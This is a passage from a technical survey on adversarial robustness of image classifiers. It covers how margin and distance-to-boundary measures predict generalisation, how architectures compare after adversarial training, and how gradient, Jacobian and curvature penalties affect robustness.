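Researchers have separately studied whether the distances of the training images can predict a network's generalisation gap, which is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. When all the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, ranking them by gap amounts to ranking them by test error.

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, applied the first-order estimate to hidden layers as well as to the input. The output of any hidden layer is the input to the layers after it, so dividing the logit margin by the norm of the margin's gradient with respect to that output approximates how far the hidden representation has to move before the label changes.

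Distances measured at hidden layers depend on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the distances measured between those two layers ten times larger. The team therefore divide each distance by a measure of how much that layer's output varies over the training set. They summarise the distances at four layers (the input and three hidden layers) with five statistics each, such as the median and quartiles, and use linear regression to predict the generalisation gap from these 20 numbers or their logarithms. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report a very strong correlation between the predicted and actual gaps.

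The team compared three CIFAR-10 networks with nearly 100% training accuracy but test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. As test accuracy rose, the hidden distances grew but the input distances shrank slightly. The strong correlation therefore isn't evidence that more accurate networks have a larger ρ(x).

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested input distances on a much larger set, with 550 networks in eight groups, trained on six image datasets. Within each group, they ranked the networks by the average first-order estimate on up to 5,000 training images and compared this ranking with the one by test accuracy. For most groups, the input distance did not predict test accuracy.

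The distance predicted much better once the team restricted the directions an image could move in. They used principal component analysis to find the three to eight directions in which each dataset's training images vary most, and measured the distance to the boundary only along combinations of those directions. In the first-order formula, this means replacing the gradient in the denominator with its projection onto the chosen directions. In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin is 0.7 and its gradient is (3, 4), so the unrestricted distance is 0.14. If the images vary only in the first pixel, the constrained distance is 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23. The team then refined the estimate with a modified DeepFool that stays within the chosen directions.

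These constrained distances outperformed hidden distances overall. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that all the networks in a group share the same input space, so constrained distances also avoid the scaling problem.

The border pixels of MNIST images are a simple example of why the restriction helps. They are black in every training image, so the network is never trained on bright borders, and a small change to these pixels may well change the label. Test images have black borders too, so the network's response to bright ones doesn't affect its test accuracy. ρ(x) allows changes to the border pixels, while the constrained distance excludes them.

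*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far an MNIST image can move in a given direction before its label changes. In a fully connected network, the average of these distances rose with test accuracy over ten passes through the data, with a correlation of 0.99. This is weak evidence of a link, since any two quantities that rise steadily over ten passes will be highly correlated. Between the first pass and the fiftieth, however, the distances grew in directions to which the network's internal representation is insensitive and shrank in the most sensitive ones. ρ(x) is the smallest distance over all directions, so it most likely depends on the sensitive ones. The average distance can therefore grow during training while ρ(x) shrinks.

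### Architectures after adversarial training

Most of the networks compared so far had ordinary training. Adversarial training increases the distances so much that the comparison between architectures has to be repeated for networks trained that way.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, trained nine architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial training. Four were standard designs, and five, called RobNets, came from an automated search for robust architectures. The attack was projected gradient descent with 100 steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. The last column below shows the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack, calculated as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unperturbed images.

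| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy under attack | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 78.38% | 45.10% | 57.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 79.15% | 45.35% | 57.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 86.43% | 46.90% | 54.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 82.72% | 47.46% | 57.4% |
| RobNet-large | 6.9 million | 78.57% | 49.24% | 62.7% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5 million | 82.79% | 52.57% | 63.5% |

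DenseNet-121 is more accurate than ResNet-18, both unperturbed and under attack, and has fewer parameters. But nearly the same share of each network's correct predictions survives the attack, so DenseNet-121's advantage under attack comes almost entirely from classifying more unperturbed images correctly. At this perturbation size, there is no sign that its correctly classified images are farther from the boundary. RobNet-free has almost the same unperturbed accuracy as DenseNet-121, but a larger share of its correct predictions survives.

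Across all nine networks, the rank correlation between unperturbed accuracy and accuracy under attack is 0.18. Replacing accuracy under attack with the surviving share gives −0.35. Neither figure means much with nine networks, five of which come from the same search, but there is no strong relation in either direction.

Guo and colleagues credit dense connections for the good results of DenseNet and the RobNets. They sampled 1,000 architectures from their search, fine-tuned each one briefly with adversarial training, and found that those with more connections tended to be more accurate under attack. They also found that accuracy rose with the number of convolutions. A connection in this search can be a convolution or a direct copy, so denser networks often have more convolutions, and it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the connections themselves.

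In a later study, *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the depth and width of WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each, while keeping its basic design fixed. They trained all 125 networks that have 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, using adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and then changed the widths of the stages separately. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps and the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

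| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (5, 5 and 5 blocks) | 46.2 million | 87.06% | 51.43% |
| 9, 7 and 1 blocks | 22.2 million | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| Standard depth, narrower last stage | 17.1 million | 87.03% | 54.28% |

The standard network ranked only 45th of the 125. Reducing the last stage made the network more robust, while reducing the first two stages usually made it less robust. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under attack varied by about six percentage points.

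Unperturbed accuracy is nearly the same for the three networks in the table, so it can't explain the difference in robustness. That difference also seems larger than the variation between repeated measurements, since the standard network appears in both the depth and the width experiments, with 51.43% in one and 52.04% in the other.

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the pattern as a balance between two effects. Adversarial training needs a network with enough capacity to fit the perturbed images, but extra depth and width also raise the upper bound on how strongly the network can amplify a perturbation. They derive this bound for random weights, so it may be far from the amplification in a trained network. The bound alone also doesn't explain why the last stage should be the one to shrink.

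*Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* also finds that earlier layers contribute more to robustness, although all layers help. It measures each layer's contribution using partial adversarial training.

Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, build on a method that treats a network's first few layers as a fixed feature extractor and looks for the smallest perturbations that give two images identical features. If two images with different labels can be given identical features by perturbing each by 0.03, no later layer can classify both correctly under perturbations of that size. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy of any classifier built on those features.

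The original method counts a layer as perfectly robust if it never maps two different inputs to the same output, even if it gives very different images nearly identical outputs. The intermediate layers of convolutional networks usually have more outputs than the image has pixels, so the method gives no information about most of them. Wang and Cullina add a random linear projection to fewer dimensions after the layer. Nearby representations are then easy to make identical, so the measure can distinguish good layers from bad ones.

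These comparisons of adversarially trained networks use only projected gradient descent, and a stronger set of attacks would probably lower the accuracies. Public leaderboards typically use AutoAttack, but they also rank networks by accuracy under attacks of a fixed size. A large network can therefore rank higher by making fewer mistakes on unperturbed images, as DenseNet-121 did against ResNet-18. The ranking also depends on the norm, as it did for the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues compared.

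### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

For a fixed architecture, adversarial training often lowers accuracy. Guo and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 has 86.43% accuracy, while Ford and colleagues report 95% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The best-known argument that some loss is unavoidable comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who in 2018 constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

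For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is 0.05 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the wrong sign less than once in a million inputs.

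An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can shift the weak features from an average of 0.05 to −0.05, or the reverse. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other label, while the strong feature keeps its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

The strong and weak features disagree on about 5% of unperturbed inputs, and on these the weak features are right. Any classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it has to follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these disagreements. The attack creates the same kind of disagreement on the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, and there the classifier follows the weak features to the wrong label at least four fifths of the time. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%.

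The proof is sound, but accuracy and robustness conflict in the example because of the features chosen for it. If the strong feature always equalled the label, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust, like the classifier in the earlier stripes example that used only orientation. Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict for photographs depends on whether the robust features of photographs are enough to identify every object, which the example doesn't show.

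Some evidence suggests that much of the vulnerability is unrelated to features that help on test images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task in which the correct decision boundary is known. With almost unlimited training data, the test errors lay close to that boundary, but adversarial examples existed almost everywhere. When they allowed only perturbations that produce images the task could have generated, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%. A network could in principle correct the errors this excluded without losing test accuracy, because such images never occur in the test set.

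Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, treat the size of the conflict as a property of each architecture. They compare the unperturbed loss of two sets of weights, one that minimises the expected loss on unperturbed inputs and one that minimises it under attack. The second set's unperturbed loss can't be lower, because the first set has the lowest by definition. The difference can be zero, and it can vary greatly between architectures. Minimising different weighted sums of the two losses gives a curve of trade-offs between these two extremes.

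With limited training data, robust training can even improve accuracy. Deng and colleagues analyse linear regression with more weights than training examples. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and some of them do arbitrarily badly on new data. Adversarial training favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm, because that norm limits how far an ℓ∞ perturbation can change a linear prediction. They prove that adversarial training is equivalent to the LASSO, a standard statistical method for preventing overfitting.

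The observed conflict may also reflect the networks in use. Ford and colleagues note that even if robustness has a strict mathematical limit, current classifiers could still be far from it, which would leave room to improve both accuracy and robustness. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*. They enlarged the feature maps that enter a network's average-pooling layer, either by enlarging the input image or by shrinking the maps less in earlier layers. These small changes improved accuracy both with and without attacks on AlexNet, VGG and two kinds of ResNet.

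## What happens when a network is trained to raise the measure?

We can differentiate the first-order estimate with respect to the network's weights, so we can use it for training as well as measurement. Because the estimate is a logit margin divided by the norm of its gradient, training can raise it by enlarging the margin, shrinking the gradient, or optimising the ratio directly.

Increasing the margin or reducing the gradient is not enough on its own, because rescaling the logits changes both without moving the decision boundary. A gradient penalty therefore needs to be combined with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which stops the network from shrinking its logits toward zero. The ratio of the margin to the gradient norm doesn't have this problem, because rescaling multiplies both by the same factor.

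### A loss on the ratio

Elsayed and colleagues act on the ratio. For an image and each wrong class k, their loss includes the term

max { 0, γ − mₖ(x) / ‖∇mₖ(x)‖ }

Here mₖ(x) is the true class's logit minus that of class k, and γ is a target distance. In the earlier three-class example the estimated distances were 0.5 and 0.3, so with γ = 0.4 the terms are 0 and 0.1. If the third class had instead outscored the true class, and the estimated distance to a tie between them were 0.3, its term would be 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The loss is the sum or the maximum of these terms, and can include the same terms for hidden layers.

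In the MNIST experiments, the target γ was 200 or 1,000. If pixels run from 0 to 1, no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart in ℓ2 or 1 apart in ℓ∞, so no true distance in those norms could reach the target. The cut-off at zero then has little effect, and training keeps working to increase the measure even for images that are already far from the boundary.

To save memory, Elsayed's group treat the gradient norm as a constant when they update the weights. Each update then raises the logit margin, giving more weight to images with small gradients, but does not directly reduce the gradients. They found that this shortcut made almost no difference to accuracy on MNIST. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, found a large difference with a related loss of their own. A fully connected MNIST network had a test error of 1.79% with ordinary training, 1.46% with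 the shortcut and 0.90% without it. Both comparisons measured test error, so they don't show how much the shortcut affects distance.

On the full training sets, networks trained with the large-margin loss had about the same test error as those trained with cross-entropy: 0.6% on MNIST, around 10% for a residual network on CIFAR-10 and 22% for an Inception network on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average estimated distance for test images was about 100 with the large-margin loss and 70 with cross-entropy, but the large-margin loss directly trains the network to increase this same first-order estimate.

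The attack results are hard to interpret. Under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, the large-margin ImageNet network had an accuracy of 44%, compared with 33% for the cross-entropy network. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 39, more than 400 times the median distance that SuperDeepFool found on a normally trained ResNet-50. The cross-entropy network had no defence and still classified a third of these images correctly, so the attack was weak. The large-margin networks also did better against the stronger iterative version, but Elsayed and colleagues didn't use a minimum-norm attack.

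### Penalising the Jacobian

The Jacobian penalty shrinks the gradients of all the logits. Jakubovitz and Giryes train with

cross-entropy + λ √( Σ ‖J(x)‖² )

where the sum runs over the training images, ‖J(x)‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They add the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. On MNIST this gave slightly better accuracy and a slightly larger distance than using it from the start.

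Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the average of ‖J(x)‖² instead, without running a backward pass for each class. They draw a random unit vector with one entry per class, weight the logits by its entries, sum them, and compute the gradient of the sum. The gradient's squared length, multiplied by the number of classes, equals ‖J(x)‖² on average.

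For example, if three logits have gradients (3, 4), (3, 0) and (−3, −4), the squared norm is 59. A vector that picks out the first, second or third logit gives an estimate of 75, 27 or 75 respectively, and the average of these is 59. For ten classes, a single estimate can easily be off by its own size, but averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces the typical error to about 12% or less. Training a LeNet this way took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training.

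The table shows what the penalty did. The distances are DeepFool's, divided by the length of the image.

| Network | Source | Test error | Jacobian norm | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Jakubovitz and Giryes | 0.92% → 1.56% | 0.14 → 0.03 | 0.207 → 0.342 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Jakubovitz and Giryes | 11.2% → 10.8% | – | 0.012 → 0.034 |
| LeNet, MNIST | Hoffman and colleagues | 1.1% → 1.0% | 32.9 → 1.1 | – |
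| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Hoffman and colleagues | 23.2% → 24.6% | 115 → 4.0 | – |

The norm falls much more than the distance grows. In the first row, the norm drops by a factor of more than four, while the distance increases by two thirds. Hoffman and colleagues cut the norm thirtyfold on MNIST, but report that the penalty can typically double the distance before accuracy suffers much. Their baseline networks for that comparison already used weight decay, which penalises large weights, and in most cases dropout. Much of the drop in the norm probably comes from smaller logits, and shrinking the logits doesn't move the boundary. Weight decay alone reduced the norm from 32.9 to 4.6, yet in their plots it smoothed the region around a test image without necessarily enlarging it.

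Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured the Jacobian norm at the images DeepFool had perturbed. It was higher there than at the original images, by 34% for the ordinary MNIST network and 75% for the penalised one. The penalty applies at the training images, and the slopes seem to rise again towards the boundary. If the margin's gradient behaves like the full Jacobian, the first-order estimate is more likely to be too high for the penalised network than for the ordinary one.

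### Differentiating through DeepFool

A loss can also use the whole DeepFool perturbation in place of its first step. Each step is a formula in the logits and their gradients, so a program can differentiate the complete run with respect to the weights. Yan and colleagues introduced this in 2018 as Deep Defense. If Δ is DeepFool's perturbation for an image, the image adds

R(−c‖Δ‖) if the network classifies it correctly, or R(d‖Δ‖) if not

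where c and d are positive constants and R is an increasing function. Lowering the loss lengthens Δ for correctly classified images. For misclassified ones, DeepFool aims at the true class, and lowering the loss brings that class closer.

The choice of R determines how much weight each image gets in training. If R is linear and a linear classifier separates two equally large classes, the best hyperplane is perpendicular to the line between the two class averages, even if it passes close to individual images. This is the conflict between average and minimum distance that Wu and Yu described. On the fully connected MNIST network, a linear R raised the test error from 1.79% to 2.26%. An exponential R, which gives little weight to images already far from the boundary, lowered it to 0.94%.

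In each training batch, Adversarial Margin Maximization (AMM) applies the penalty to a correctly classified image only if its perturbation is the shortest in its class and among the shortest fifth in the batch. This reduced the error to 0.90%. The table gives more results, with distances measured as the average ℓ2 length of DeepFool's perturbations.

| Dataset | Network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, AMM | Distance, ordinary | Distance, AMM |
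|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 1.79% | 0.90% | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.87% | 0.56% | 1.07 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 14.93% | 13.87% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network-in-network | 10.39% | 9.87% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 5.96% | 5.75% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 5.75% | 5.61% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.85% | 23.54% | 0.82 | 1.74 |

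Yan and colleagues made 24 such comparisons on five datasets, and in every one the error fell and the distance grew. Training this way takes 6 to 14 times as long as usual per pass through the data and uses 2 to 4 times as much memory.

The "ordinary" columns also compare LeNet, network-in-network and DenseNet under one distance measure. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 has the lowest error and the shortest distance of the three. DeepFool tends to overestimate the distance more on deep networks, so the true gap may be wider. On CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40's distance is 0.04 and LeNet's is 0.11, but on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the two distances are almost equal.

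Network-in-network has a slightly larger distance than LeNet on all three datasets. The original DeepFool paper, which divided each distance by the norm of the image and used differently trained networks, found the opposite order. Training can easily have a larger effect than this difference between architectures. For example, a LeNet trained with AMM has a larger distance than an ordinary network-in-network.

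The weakness of these results is that DeepFool is used both to train the network and to measure its robustness. On deep networks, DeepFool's perturbations can run nearly parallel to the boundary, so training could lengthen them by making DeepFool's path less direct, without moving the boundary. Bastani had already shown with LeNet that fine-tuning against one attack may barely help against another. Yan and colleagues reply that Deep Defense also helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack in their earlier work, but the AMM distances come from DeepFool alone.

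### Penalising curvature

In 2019 Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers proposed a penalty on the curvature of the training loss. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, restate the reasoning. (They are not the team behind the RobNets.) Let ξ be how much the loss must rise before a two-class network changes its label, ∇ the gradient of the loss, and ‖H‖ the largest eigenvalue, in size, of its Hessian. In a quadratic model of the loss, the distance is at least

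2ξ / (‖∇‖ + √(‖∇‖² + 2‖H‖ξ))

With no curvature, the bound is ξ/‖∇‖, the linear estimate. If ξ is 0.6 and ‖∇‖ is 1, the bound is 0.6 for ‖H‖ = 0, 0.48 for ‖H‖ = 1 and 0.26 for ‖H‖ = 10. So lowering the curvature raises the bound, even if the gradient stays the same.

Lower curvature also makes a linear estimate more accurate, because the slope changes less with distance from the image. In the earlier example with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, the first-order estimate was 0.5. If the margin's curvature is never more than 3 in size, the true distance to a tie is between 0.431 and 0.667. If it is never more than 1, the range narrows to 0.472–0.536, and the estimate is off by at most 7%. This accuracy requires low curvature all the way to the boundary, which a penalty evaluated only at the training images doesn't ensure.

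### How the penalties relate on ReLU networks

Guo and colleagues show that these penalties are closely related on a two-class ReLU network. Let ν be the length of the logit margin's gradient, which is the denominator of the first-order estimate, and let p be the probability the network gives to the correct class. The last two columns of the table give the number that multiplies ν².

| Penalty | Formula | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.99 |
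|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Lipschitz (differences between logit gradients) | ν²/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input gradient (squared gradient of the loss) | (1 − p)²ν² | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Curvature (largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian) | p(1 − p)ν² | 0.24 | 0.0099 |

The Jacobian penalty is the sum of the squared lengths of the two logits' gradients, which is never less than ν²/2. Adding the same vector to both gradients leaves the margin unchanged, so the penalty is smallest when the gradients are equal and opposite, and it then equals the cross-Lipschitz penalty. Guo and colleagues prove this for training that changes only the last layer. They also fine-tuned two kinds of LeNet to tell sevens from ones in MNIST, over a range of penalty strengths and with ten runs each. The Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties gave similar robustness under nearly all settings of four attacks.

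It follows from the third row that penalising the exact loss Hessian of a ReLU network shrinks the margin's gradient but does not directly make the logits more linear, because this Hessian does not capture the kinks where units switch. A finite-difference version can capture them.

The curvature penalty nevertheless did best in the sevens-and-ones test once it was reasonably strong. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how it treats confident predictions. They left it out of their ten-class test, where computing it seemed to need approximations.

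Confidence might also explain why the input-gradient penalty did worst in the comparison by Jakubovitz and Giryes. This penalty nearly vanishes on images the network already classifies with confidence, as it does most MNIST images. It raised DeepFool's relative distance on MNIST from 0.207 to only 0.234, against 0.290 for the cross-Lipschitz penalty and 0.342 for the Jacobian penalty. But Guo's group found the other two penalties nearly equivalent, which doesn't fit the gap between them here, so the strength chosen for each penalty probably matters too.

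Guo and colleagues also argue that more confident predictions lie farther from the decision boundary. But their distance formula uses a quadratic model of the loss, which overestimates the distance for confident predictions. If the logits are linear, the formula gives 1.2 times the exact distance at p = 0.9 and 2.6 times at p = 0.993. Some of the apparent benefit of confidence therefore comes from the error in the quadratic model.

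### When the logit margin alone ranks the images

For many robustly trained networks, images can be ranked by distance to the decision boundary without the denominator. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if images with larger logit margins over the runner-up class are always farther from the boundary. They tested 32 robustly trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using FAB, a minimum-norm attack, for the ℓ∞ distance.

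Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. At τ = 0.75, the logit margin puts seven out of eight pairs of images in the right order. The logit margin needs only one forward pass, so using it as a warning system takes little compute. A threshold that flagged 95% of the images with a label change within 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the others.

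If the first-order formula roughly holds, the gradient norms in these networks can't vary between images in a way that makes the order of the distances very different from the order of the margins. Suppose two images have margins of 2 and 4. With gradient norms of 10 and 10, the distances are 0.2 and 0.4. With norms of 10 and 15, they are 0.2 and 0.27, which is still the same order, but norms of 10 and 30 would reverse it. So the norms can vary, as long as the gradient norm grows by a smaller factor than the margin. This is an inference, since the correlations don't include gradient norms. It fits Ngnawé and colleagues' suggestion that the layers before the last one roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the direction of the boundary.

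The constant differs between networks, and rescaling the logits changes it, so logit margins can't show which of two networks is more robust. A high τ doesn't mean that a network is robust either, because Ngnawé and colleagues found no dependence of τ on robust accuracy.

The two exceptions, with τ of 0.28 and 0.43, both come from methods designed to maximise the distance to the boundary in the input space, one by Ding and co-workers (2020) and one by Xu and co-workers (2023). Such training can increase an image's distance from the boundary by lowering its gradient without changing its logit margin, which would break the link between margin and distance. Two networks are too few to establish this. The last hidden layer still contains information about the distance. When Ngnawé's group used 5,000 images to train a small extra network to predict the distance from that layer's output, τ rose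 to 0.57 and 0.62.

### Other attacks

Hoffman and colleagues tested their networks most broadly. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty improved accuracy under projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack more than adversarial training did, though that training was mild, with fast gradient sign steps of up to 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the penalty also improved accuracy under Carlini–Wagner, but results under projected gradient descent were mixed for large perturbations when they combined the penalty with adversarial training.

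The penalised networks were also more accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with added random noise. Gradient masking can't explain that gain, so at least part of their improvement is probably real. On ImageNet, a penalised ResNet-18 did better under both attacks but was not visibly more accurate under random noise. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that the network was already robust to noise without the penalty. The ImageNet result is ambiguous, because a real improvement may not show up in a noise test.

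The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. On a normally trained ResNet-50, the Carlini–Wagner attack found perturbations more than twice as long as SuperDeepFool's, and in Hoffman's tests it failed on some ResNet-18 images. Running SuperDeepFool or a pool of minimum-norm attacks on the same networks before and after the penalty would estimate the gains more accurately.

The two distance-maximising networks that lacked margin consistency were tested with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues list robust accuracies of 41.4% for Ding's network and 63.9% for Xu's, with 84.4% and 93.7% on unperturbed images. Other networks with the same architecture as Xu's reach a robust accuracy of about 67%. Training for distance can therefore produce robustness that survives a strong attack. But both methods build on adversarial training, and Xu's also uses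 FAB to find the nearest boundary point, so these results don't show that penalising the gradient at the original image would work as well.
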